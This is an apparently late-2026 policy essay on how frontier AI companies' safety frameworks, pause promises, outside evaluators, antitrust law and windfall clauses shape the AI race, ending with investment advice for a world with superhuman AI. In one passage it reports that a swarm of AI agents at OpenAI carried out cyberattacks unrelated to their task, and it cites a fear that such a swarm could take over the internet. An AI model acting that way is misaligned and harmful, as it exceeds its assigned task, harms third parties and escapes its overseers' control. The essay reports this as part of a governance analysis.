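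Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement directly. The closest to a reply is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay from the same month that defends the company's strategy. Amodei writes that Anthropic sets an example and uses market pressure to make others follow it, which he calls a race to the top. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

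The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is decent evidence for Amodei's idea of a race to the top. But rivals that copy Anthropic's promises may also follow when it withdraws them.

### What each company may do if a rival goes ahead

All three leading companies have left themselves some freedom in case a competitor proceeds without equal safeguards. OpenAI's wording below comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's from the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

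| Company | What it may do | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Continue without meeting its industry-wide recommendations | If the danger from rivals is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report |
| OpenAI | Lower the safeguards it requires | It must confirm what the rival has done, announce the change, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival |
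| Google DeepMind | Decline to adopt some protections if similar organisations don't adopt them | No specific procedure |

OpenAI's clause has the best protection against a race to the bottom. Two companies that both followed it couldn't push each other to weaken their safeguards, because neither may become less protective than the other. A careless third company could still lead both to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level.

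Anthropic relies more on consent. Its executives need other people's agreement to use a rival's behaviour as an excuse, and the trust chooses most of the board. If a comparison with competitors played a "major role" in the decision, the executives must publish it and explain its effect, but they judge whether its role was major. Google DeepMind's wording is the weakest of the three because it doesn't indicate how careful the other organisations would have to be.

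### Three companies at the same threshold

Suppose companies A, B and C reach the same dangerous capability three months apart, and each needs nine months to finish its safeguards. The table shows how long each would stop under different promises.

| Promise | A stops for | B stops for | C stops for | Who goes ahead without full safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop until the safeguards are ready, whatever rivals do | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months | Nobody |
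| The same, but C makes no promise | 9 months | 9 months | 0 | C |
| Stop only while clearly ahead | 3 months | 0 | 0 | All three |
| Stop only after both rivals have stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 | All three |
| Stop on arrival, and resume early only if a rival goes ahead | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months | Nobody |
| The same, but C makes no promise | 6 months | 3 months | 0 | All three |

Anthropic's argument is strongest when companies A and B stop unconditionally and C doesn't. C takes the lead in month 6, but A can't resume until month 9 and B can't resume until month 12. C, the least careful company, would then have a head start of several months, which could be decisive if AI is speeding up its own development by then.

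A conditional promise to pause has to make stopping the default, so that a rival's behaviour can end a pause but isn't needed to start one. If each company stops when it reaches the threshold and resumes early only when a rival goes ahead, they all finish their safeguards. The usual objection to conditional promises, that nobody stops if every company waits for the others, applies only when each company promises to stop after its rivals have.

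Such a promise is fragile because C can end everyone's pause by ignoring it. A would then resume with two-thirds of its safeguards finished and B with one-third. Whether that is worse than letting C race alone depends on whether the danger comes mainly from the most capable system or from every unsafe one. Economists' models of slowing AI development differ on this point.

If all three companies adopted Anthropic's rule for a company in the lead, A would stop for three months at most, and might not stop at all because B would already be close. In version 3.0 Anthropic also promised to match its competitors' safety if all those at the threshold could make a strong case that their models were safe. But when B arrives in month 3, neither company has finished its safeguards, so neither can make that case and the promise doesn't apply. The current version adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider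 pausing" in other cases too, which doesn't commit it to pausing.

A company could close part of this gap by promising to stop for a minimum period, say three months, whatever its rivals do. It could also promise not to resume early until an outsider had confirmed that a rival had gone ahead. The minimum would limit what the company could lose, and any rival that reached the threshold during the stop would know that at least one competitor had already paused.

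### What makes a promise harder to abandon

Companies often back away from voluntary promises that become expensive to keep. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that all four had gradually reversed course.

When a company publishes its safety policy, outsiders can see if it later weakens its commitments. Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with a log of changes, and it publicly grades itself on a list of safety goals. In February it set a goal of building an internal system that would find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as everyone in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October, nearly three months early. But these goals are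 "not hard commitments", and a company that grades itself has an incentive to choose goals it expects to meet.

Laws can penalize companies that break their safety commitments. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes at its third-quarter pace. The European Union's AI Act allows larger fines for developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at the same pace. Companies can show compliance with the act by following an EU code of practice, which also requires them to have a safety framework and to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

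SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their frameworks but not for weakening them. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also meets the law's requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. California may therefore have no power to enforce the policy's promise to delay while in the lead.

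Outsiders can check whether a company keeps its promises only if they can see what happens inside it. To allow this, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic in September 2026. They are supposed to check safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how Anthropic trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

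Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access that should let evaluators watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so its independence is less obvious than a non-profit's.

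In October, Anthropic brought in six METR employees and gave them workspace, equipment and access to internal tools. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, according to the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require METR to remove some sensitive findings, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

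That power mattered within weeks. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. This is a fair reason, since publishing research secrets could speed up the race, but it means that outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on that material.

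Having evaluators who can publish unwelcome conclusions is better than having a company report on itself. But their job is to check and report, and Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models. An unfavorable report will slow a release only if directors, governments or customers act on it.

### Signs that a commitment is weakening

Companies sometimes have good reasons to redefine a threshold, so outsiders need to check whether it became stricter or looser. Anthropic's February 2026 threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a team cause far more damage than COVID-19. Since May, it has covered models that can substitute for scarce world-class experts and help cause damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new wording requires less damage but apparently a more capable model. A company that changes a threshold could test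 its newest model against both versions and publish the results. Outsiders would have reason to be suspicious of the change if the model crossed only the old threshold.

A late report is more worrying if the company responds by relaxing the deadline. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days late, a minor delay by itself. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Under the current policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Because the 30 days start only with that determination, Anthropic can take longer to decide without missing the deadline. METR's review of the July models appeared almost four months after the date it covered, which is a long time if AI progress has doubled in speed.

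Comparing the verbs in old and new versions of a commitment makes vague actions easier to spot. Anthropic's commitment changed from a requirement to "pause training" in 2023 to a delay "as needed" in 2026. Phrases like "strong argument" are also vague unless someone outside the company decides what counts as strong.

A commitment is weaker when the company alone decides whether it applies. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so if it wrongly concludes that one hasn't, it also avoids the review that might catch the mistake. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review anyway, which helps if the trustees know when to ask. A stronger rule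 would use an outside evaluator's estimate whenever the company's own is within, say, 10% of the threshold.

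## Agreeing with rivals to slow down

The safety frameworks of all three leading companies allow them to relax their safeguards if a competitor goes ahead. An agreement between competitors could remove that excuse, because each would hold back knowing the others were doing the same. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported this idea on the day Amodei proposed it in September 2026. By early December the companies had agreed to audits of their safety controls, but not to any limit on how fast they develop AI.

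### What an agreement has to settle

Companies that want to slow down together have to choose what to limit.

| Limit | What it would slow | How an inspector could check | How a company could get round it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of compute spent on capability research | Most progress, including on models that stay inside the company | Compare records of chip use with the projects they served | Label the research as safety work or customer service |
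| Size of training runs | The largest new models | Monitor big clusters of chips | Split the work into smaller runs, or improve existing models |
| Releases | Public access to new models | Watch what the company sells | Use the new model privately |
| Use of AI in AI research | Recursive self-improvement | Read logs of what AI agents do inside the company | Describe the research as ordinary programming |

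A limit on releases is the easiest to check, but it does little about recursive self-improvement, which can continue on unreleased models. Limiting the use of AI in AI research addresses that danger directly. But someone would have to decide whether using a model to fix a researcher's code counts as AI research, and nearly all of the companies' programming now involves AI.

Limits on compute can also delay AI progress less than their size suggests. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cutting capability research from 50% to 25% of compute lengthens an 18-month takeoff by only about four months. Research doesn't slow in proportion to the compute it loses, and the companies' stock of chips keeps growing. To gain a year or two for safety work, the share would therefore have to be very low or fall over time.

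The agreement also needs a penalty large enough to deter cheating. If competition is as strong as Gan assumes, a secret three-month head start would raise one company's chance of beating two equal rivals from 33% to about 38.5%. If the prize is worth $1 trillion, that is an expected gain of $52 billion. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching the company, and it kept its lead either way, the fine would have to exceed $103 billion, about 100,000 times the largest fine for a violation of California's AI safety law. The other companies could instead threaten to resume full speed. This would not require a court, but carrying out the threat would end the agreement.

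The companies must also decide who has to join. An agreement that left out one company with a competitive model and plenty of chips would probably collapse as soon as that company pulled ahead, but waiting for every developer in the world to sign would delay the agreement indefinitely.

### From a conditional offer to an audit deadline

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner", according to a passage quoted in Lawfare. This was weaker than a promise, and the companies had no agreed way to verify a pause.

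The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down later and didn't call for an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing these tools before the government got involved.

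On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown. He cited AI's growing role in its own development and an incident in which a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that their governments then seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic's only firm promise was to let evaluators work inside the company.

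Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the proposals the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

On 29 September Trump hosted AI companies at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI in general. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They promised to check their own safety controls and have outsiders audit them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

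In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and control the pace of frontier AI development more broadly. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them. By then, evaluators from METR were working inside Anthropic, so one company had put that part of his September plan into practice, but binding speed limits were still only a proposal.

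On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start work before they know what standard to apply.

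### What the Accord requires

Each company that signed the Accord is supposed to set up four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board, also independent, to oversee what these checks find

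The signatories also plan regular meetings to agree on safety standards. The Accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a description of the Accord as "morally binding". According to the Accord's text, it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

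Gan argues that the Accord won't slow the race, because it doesn't limit how much compute a company can put into capability research. Even if the four layers were compulsory, a company that sped up would still improve its chance of winning and bear only part of the danger.

The audits could still reduce the danger by getting companies to do more or better safety work, but in Gan's model the companies then use some of the extra safety to go faster. If audits made safety research 25% more productive and the companies' speed stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies raise their research share from 50% to 61% of compute, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, the faster race cancels between a quarter and a third of the safety gain.

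Gan also considers what would happen if every company raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute. The chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%, which is still very high but lower than the 57% that would remain if one company alone nearly stopped its capability research. The model may understate the benefit. In it, the racing companies put all their remaining compute into capability research and use none to serve customers. Real companies need revenue, so they probably couldn't offset the extra safety work to that extent. However, hiring an auditor is unlikely to increase a company's safety research fivefold.

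Gan is right that the Accord contains no speed limit, so it shouldn't be counted as a slowdown. But audits are a sensible place to start. Companies can't rely on a limit if nobody can check it, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable. An auditor who already knows a company's systems could later measure its research compute or confirm that it had stopped a training run. If the companies waited to hire auditors until they had agreed on a limit, they might lose months when delay would do the most harm.

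Audits can also slow companies down if a bad result has consequences. The AI Futures Project imagines a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. It judges that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, though both figures are illustrative. The Accord would use much the same kind of assessor, but it doesn't set a level of risk at which a company has to stop.

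The auditors also have to be good. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from stricter requirements, but her question is fair. A company that could choose any auditor, pay it and keep the findings private would risk little by hiring a weak one.

### What competitors can legally agree

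American antitrust law makes a joint slowdown much riskier than slowing down alone. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits. A promise not to develop better products looks similar to a limit on output. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back pollution-control technology, and they settled.

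| What competitors do | Legal risk | Safer way to do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish safety findings and test methods | Low | Leave out prices and future product plans |
| Develop shared safety tests or standards | Usually moderate | Use an open standards body or a registered joint venture |
| Exchange compute budgets, training progress or release dates | High | Give them to an independent evaluator who reports only whether each company has complied |
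| Agree to limit research, training or releases | Highest | Have the government require the limit by law |
| Ask the government together for a speed limit | Low | Keep private deals about speed out of the request |

Companies hold back for longer when each can quickly see how fast its rivals are moving, but sharing that information raises antitrust concerns because competitors could use it to coordinate against their customers. An evaluator could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a company is within the limit or over it, which would reveal much less about the company's plans. The limit itself would still need legal protection.

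A lawsuit has already challenged the September endorsements. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the complaint traces the alleged coordination to the July employee statement. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself or ask the government for rules, but they object to companies using an agreement to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

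Public support for an essay seems weak evidence of an agreement, particularly when the essay asks for government help to reach one. It is also unclear whether customers would lose, because a limit on research would delay better models but, as Gan points out, would free compute to serve customers with current ones. Still, the suit shows how quickly a company can face legal costs just for answering a rival's proposal in public.

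Companies can already do a lot of joint safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room than the debate over a waiver suggests. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, qualifying research ventures and standards work are judged under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their venture can also limit their liability to ordinary damages instead of the usual triple damages. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources as ways to reduce catastrophic risk, but warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial work.

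A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion. These offer some reassurance, but private plaintiffs can still sue. Lawfare suggests the agencies could reinstate and update their guidance so that companies know good-faith safety research won't be treated as automatically illegal.

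In September Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between companies or issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

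Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, though many wanted guidance or quick answers to requests for review letters. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. In that case, professional engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe work, and the court rejected that defence.

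That case is a good reason not to rely on the rule of reason for an actual speed limit. A narrow waiver for talks might help companies design one, but a law that set the limit would be much safer than a private agreement, because each company would slow down to comply with the law without promising its rivals anything. Amodei's November proposal for legislation fits this approach better than his September request.

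### Changing what the winner gets

Companies could also weaken the incentive to cheat by reducing the reward for winning. Two proposals for doing this predate the current debate.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If OpenAI kept that promise, the leading project would have one less rival and more people and compute for safety work.

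OpenAI's promise is hard to rely on, because the company would have to judge whether a competitor was careful enough and close enough to success. Its investors would presumably object to giving up potential profits without compensation. The promise could also intensify the early part of a race, since whoever was ahead when it took effect would gain a rival's help. If a company left the market to help its main competitor, antitrust authorities would probably examine the deal much as they would a merger.

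Under a windfall clause, a company pledges that if it wins the AI race, it will give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion a year. The pledge costs little to make today because no company earns close to that much. But its effect on the race depends heavily on who receives the money.

The table shows one company's expected payoff in the lower-danger version of the earlier example, where two companies compete for a prize of 100.

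| What the winner does with the prize | Careful, rival careful | Fast, rival careful | Careful, rival fast | Fast, rival fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps all of it | 47.5 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 37.5 |
| Gives half to the public | 23.8 | 29.8 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| Gives half to the rival | 47.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 37.5 |

If the winner gives half the prize to the public, every payoff halves and rushing is still the better choice. But if that half goes to the rival, being careful is better whatever the rival does. A company that rushes is more likely to win, but it receives 50 whether it wins or loses, and rushing makes it more likely that there will be no prize at all. Each company ends up with 47.5 on average, compared with 37.5 when they race for the whole prize. In this example, any loser's share above about 35 is enough.

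Pledging part of the prize to the public can still help if executives care about more than the company's profits. If they value the public's share as much as their own, a pledge of about 55% makes caution the better choice, because the public benefits whichever company wins. A pledge also shrinks the company's prize, which gives executives' fear for their own lives more influence on the decision. With half the prize pledged, caution becomes the better choice once they rate the harm a catastrophe would do them, beyond the lost prize, at more than 60, compared with 120 without a pledge.

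*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that companies would benefit from joining a profit-pooling scheme in a wide range of situations, and would join more often when the race is more dangerous. However, a company with superhuman AI might be powerful enough to refuse to pay. Antitrust authorities also associate profit pooling among competitors with cartels, so the companies would need government approval.

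Google already has a weak version of this incentive because its 13.4% stake in Anthropic would give it part of the prize if Anthropic won. But the stake is well below the 35% needed in the example, and Anthropic has no comparable claim on Google's profits.

### Objections to a joint slowdown

Government officials suspect that the companies mainly want protection from competition. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, and argued that they were seeking barriers to protect their position (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse, though they propose a way to structure safety talks. A speed limit that applied only to the leading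 companies would help smaller ones catch up. The suspicion is better founded for audits and other fixed costs, which a company with Anthropic's revenue can pay far more easily than a start-up. A law could exempt developers below a high compute threshold, and any antitrust waiver could expire after a year or two unless the government renewed it.

Chinese developers are a bigger problem for a long slowdown than for a short one. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so those companies could pause for a few months without necessarily losing their lead. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports, and he praised the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline lets governments warn each other, but it can't show whether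 either side is training a stronger model. A slowdown of several years would need inspections in both countries.

Developers of open-weight models are also hard to include, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A limit on large training runs could apply to these developers before they publish, but only in countries that enforce it. Elsewhere, the practical options are to restrict access to large numbers of chips and use the time gained to prepare for the models that will come out anyway.

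Critics also object to companies judging themselves. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition can cause a race to the bottom but doesn't trust the industry to restrain itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf replies that supervisors influence banks only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf is right about this, and the objection also applies to the Accord. Amodei partly answers it in his November proposal by asking for legislation, but until Congress acts, a company that ignores its evaluators or auditors mainly risks bad publicity.

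Finally, slowing down could do enormous harm by postponing the benefits of AI. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, delaying it by one year would mean 20 million more deaths. That is a quarter of 1% of the world's population, so the slowdown would, on average, save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could reduce the risk greatly, and he expects progress to seem fast even with pacing. But if companies spent the year waiting for one another and did little safety work, people would lose a year of benefits for almost no reduction in risk.

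## Building a portfolio for a world with superhuman AI

People outside the frontier companies can choose what to own before AI's effects arrive, even though they can't set its pace. They might buy AI shares to profit from faster progress than the market expects. They might also want investments that would make up for lost wages. Donors might want to have the most money when it can do the most good. These aims call for different amounts of AI shares, and someone who confuses them can take a large gamble while thinking it is insurance.

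### Insuring a wage

Suppose a person has savings of 100 and expects wages of 100. If AI transforms the economy, wages fall to 40 and AI shares return 300%. If it doesn't, wages hold and the shares lose 30%. Savings kept in cash earn nothing. With *x* in AI shares, the person ends up with 140 + 3*x* if AI transforms the economy and 200 − 0.3*x* if it doesn't. The two totals are equal when *x* is about 18.

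| Savings in AI shares | If AI transforms the economy | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 140 | 200 |
| 18 | 194.5 | 194.5 |
| 50 | 290 | 185 |
| 100 | 440 | 170 |

The first 18 shares narrow the gap between the two outcomes. With more than 18, the person is better off if AI transforms the economy, so the extra shares are a bet on AI.

The shares beat cash on average if the chance of transformation is above about 9%. Someone who puts it at 20% should expect an average return of 36%. The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run, would have that person put 40% of their savings into AI shares (ignoring wages). At a 15% chance, it would be only 22%. The right size for the bet therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. The 18% holding that equalises the two outcomes doesn't depend on that probability, which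 only determines what the insurance costs on average. At a 5% chance of transformation, a holding of 18 loses about 2.5 on average, which a cautious person might accept, as homeowners accept the cost of fire insurance.

The amount needed changes a lot with the other assumptions.

| What changes | AI shares needed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 18 | 194.5 either way |
| The government takes half the gains on AI shares | 33 | 190 either way |
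| The share price doubled before the person bought | 36 | 176 either way |
| Private companies make most of the gains, and listed AI shares rise only 20% | 120, more than all the savings | At most 160 if AI transforms the economy, and 170 if it doesn't |
| The person has ten years of wages at stake | 182, more than all the savings | At most 800 if AI transforms the economy, and 1,070 if it doesn't |
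| Customers keep the gains, and AI shares lose 30% either way | None would help | 140 or 200 without any shares |

A buyer who waits until the shares have doubled gives up about 24 in the ordinary case to be fully insured, instead of 5.5. At that price, the shares beat cash on average only if the chance of transformation is above 39%.

If the gains from AI go to customers through lower prices, AI shares are useless as insurance, but the person may not need insurance. If the prices of everything they buy fell 30%, 140 would buy as much as 200 does now. Cheaper software and legal advice wouldn't have that effect for someone who spends most of their income on rent.

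Young workers have the most future wages to insure, but their savings are small by comparison. Employees of AI companies need the opposite hedge because their pay already rises and falls with AI. If an engineer's wages would go to 150 in a boom and 60 in a bust, selling some AI shares would provide insurance, while buying more would widen the gap.

### The price of protection

If many people want this insurance, they will push up the price of AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity*, by the Federal Reserve economist Andrew Chen, models a household that can buy listed shares but not founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet. In the main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends on AI shares more than triple, while other dividends rise by 20%. The household is quite averse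 to risk (*γ* = 4), so each extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to it after the leap as before.

The model gives these prices, as multiples of yearly dividends:

| Yearly chance of the leap | Chance that the leap causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

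If superhuman AI has a 1% chance of arriving each year and poses no risk of extinction, buyers pay twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. They accept less income in ordinary years in exchange for protection against losing their wages. A retired person has no wages to lose, so they would be paying for insurance they don't need.

The evidence that this is happening is weak. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but some of the difference reflects faster growth in earnings. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen says in the preface that one proposition is wrong as written. It states that households unable to insure themselves might block AI development that benefits society overall, which holds only if there is no extinction risk. The prices above don't depend on this proposition.

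The paper's results on government transfers may matter more to people with few savings. In a more extreme example, output grows tenfold but the household's consumption halves. If the government taxed AI owners' consumption at 30% and wasted over a quarter of the money, the household would still consume 3.5 times as much as before the leap. A heavy tax on AI gains weakens private insurance, but the revenue can more than replace that insurance if it goes to people who lose their wages.

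Investors whose AI shares are expropriated without transfers end up worse off than if they had bought no insurance. A person who held 18 in AI shares and lost them all in the transformation would have 122, compared with 140 if they had kept everything in cash.

### Saving before wages disappear

If machines eventually do all the work, wages could stop being a useful source of income, and people would live on what they own or what the government gives them. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, build on the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that the rich grow their wealth faster because they save more and earn higher returns. For example, the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and returns rose with endowment size. Unequal ownership of capital has a limited effect on incomes while most income comes from work. According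 to Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell thinks Piketty was probably wrong about the past but will be right about a fully automated economy.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the wealth gap could grow. Say one family has 100, earns 10% a year and saves 80% of that, while another has 10, earns 8% and saves 40%. After 30 years, the first has about 1,006, the second has about 26, and a family that started with nothing still has nothing. The first family's wealth has gone from ten times the second's to 39 times.

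That is a reason to own some capital before full automation, though not necessarily a lot. Someone who spends $30,000 a year needs $600,000 to live on a 5% real return, but only $200,000 if the return is 15%, and very fast growth could raise returns that much. Those returns may be hard to get, however. Forethought also reports Trammell's view that returns are moving to private markets, which most small savers can't enter. If everyone saved more for the same reason, their efforts would partly cancel out, as they do in Maresca's model of households competing for capital.

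In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) separates two of the essay's claims: that labour's share of income will fall to zero, and that a progressive global tax on capital is close to the only way to stop extreme inequality. Both depend on details such as how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying the tax. Wear can greatly reduce an investor's return. For example, a data centre that earns 40% of its cost each year but loses 35% of its value gives its owner only 5%.

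Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated and even absurd assumptions. The most important one for savers is that property rights will survive. Shares are worth something only if the people or machines in charge still honour them. Saving makes sense for the large range of futures where they do, but it offers little protection in the rest.

### How each asset could fail

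| Asset | Why it might gain | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmakers | AI needs more chips than factories can make | Supply catches up, or AI helps rivals design equally good chips |
| Cloud companies | They rent out scarce computing and own stakes in AI companies | They overbuild, or a large tenant can't pay |
| AI laboratories | They are closest to the prize | Rivals win, customers keep the gains, or founders and governments put other aims ahead of profit |
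| Electricity | Data centres need huge amounts of it | Regulators cap profits, voters block data centres, or chips become much more efficient |
| Land | Nobody can make more of it in a good location | Location matters less, or governments tax it, since owners can't move it |
| Long-term bonds | They gain if AI disappoints and interest rates fall | Fast growth could push up interest rates and wipe out most of their value |
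| Call options | They can return many times their cost | They expire before the forecast comes true |
| Cash | It pays bills and lets its owner buy after a crash | It misses the boom, and inflation erodes it |

Investors who forecast AI correctly still have to work out which companies will benefit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, expects superintelligence in 2028 but doesn't think Nvidia will keep its position. Landymore (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless*, quotes his view that it "cannot survive in its current form for more than a few years". His fund prefers companies that supply memory chips, computing power and energy. Huxiu's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026) reports that he considers memory and computing power scarce and expects investments in them to pay for themselves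 quickly.

Investors can buy shares in the laboratories directly only after they list, when the price already reflects much of the growth. As shareholders, they are also paid only after many creditors. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic has $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure.

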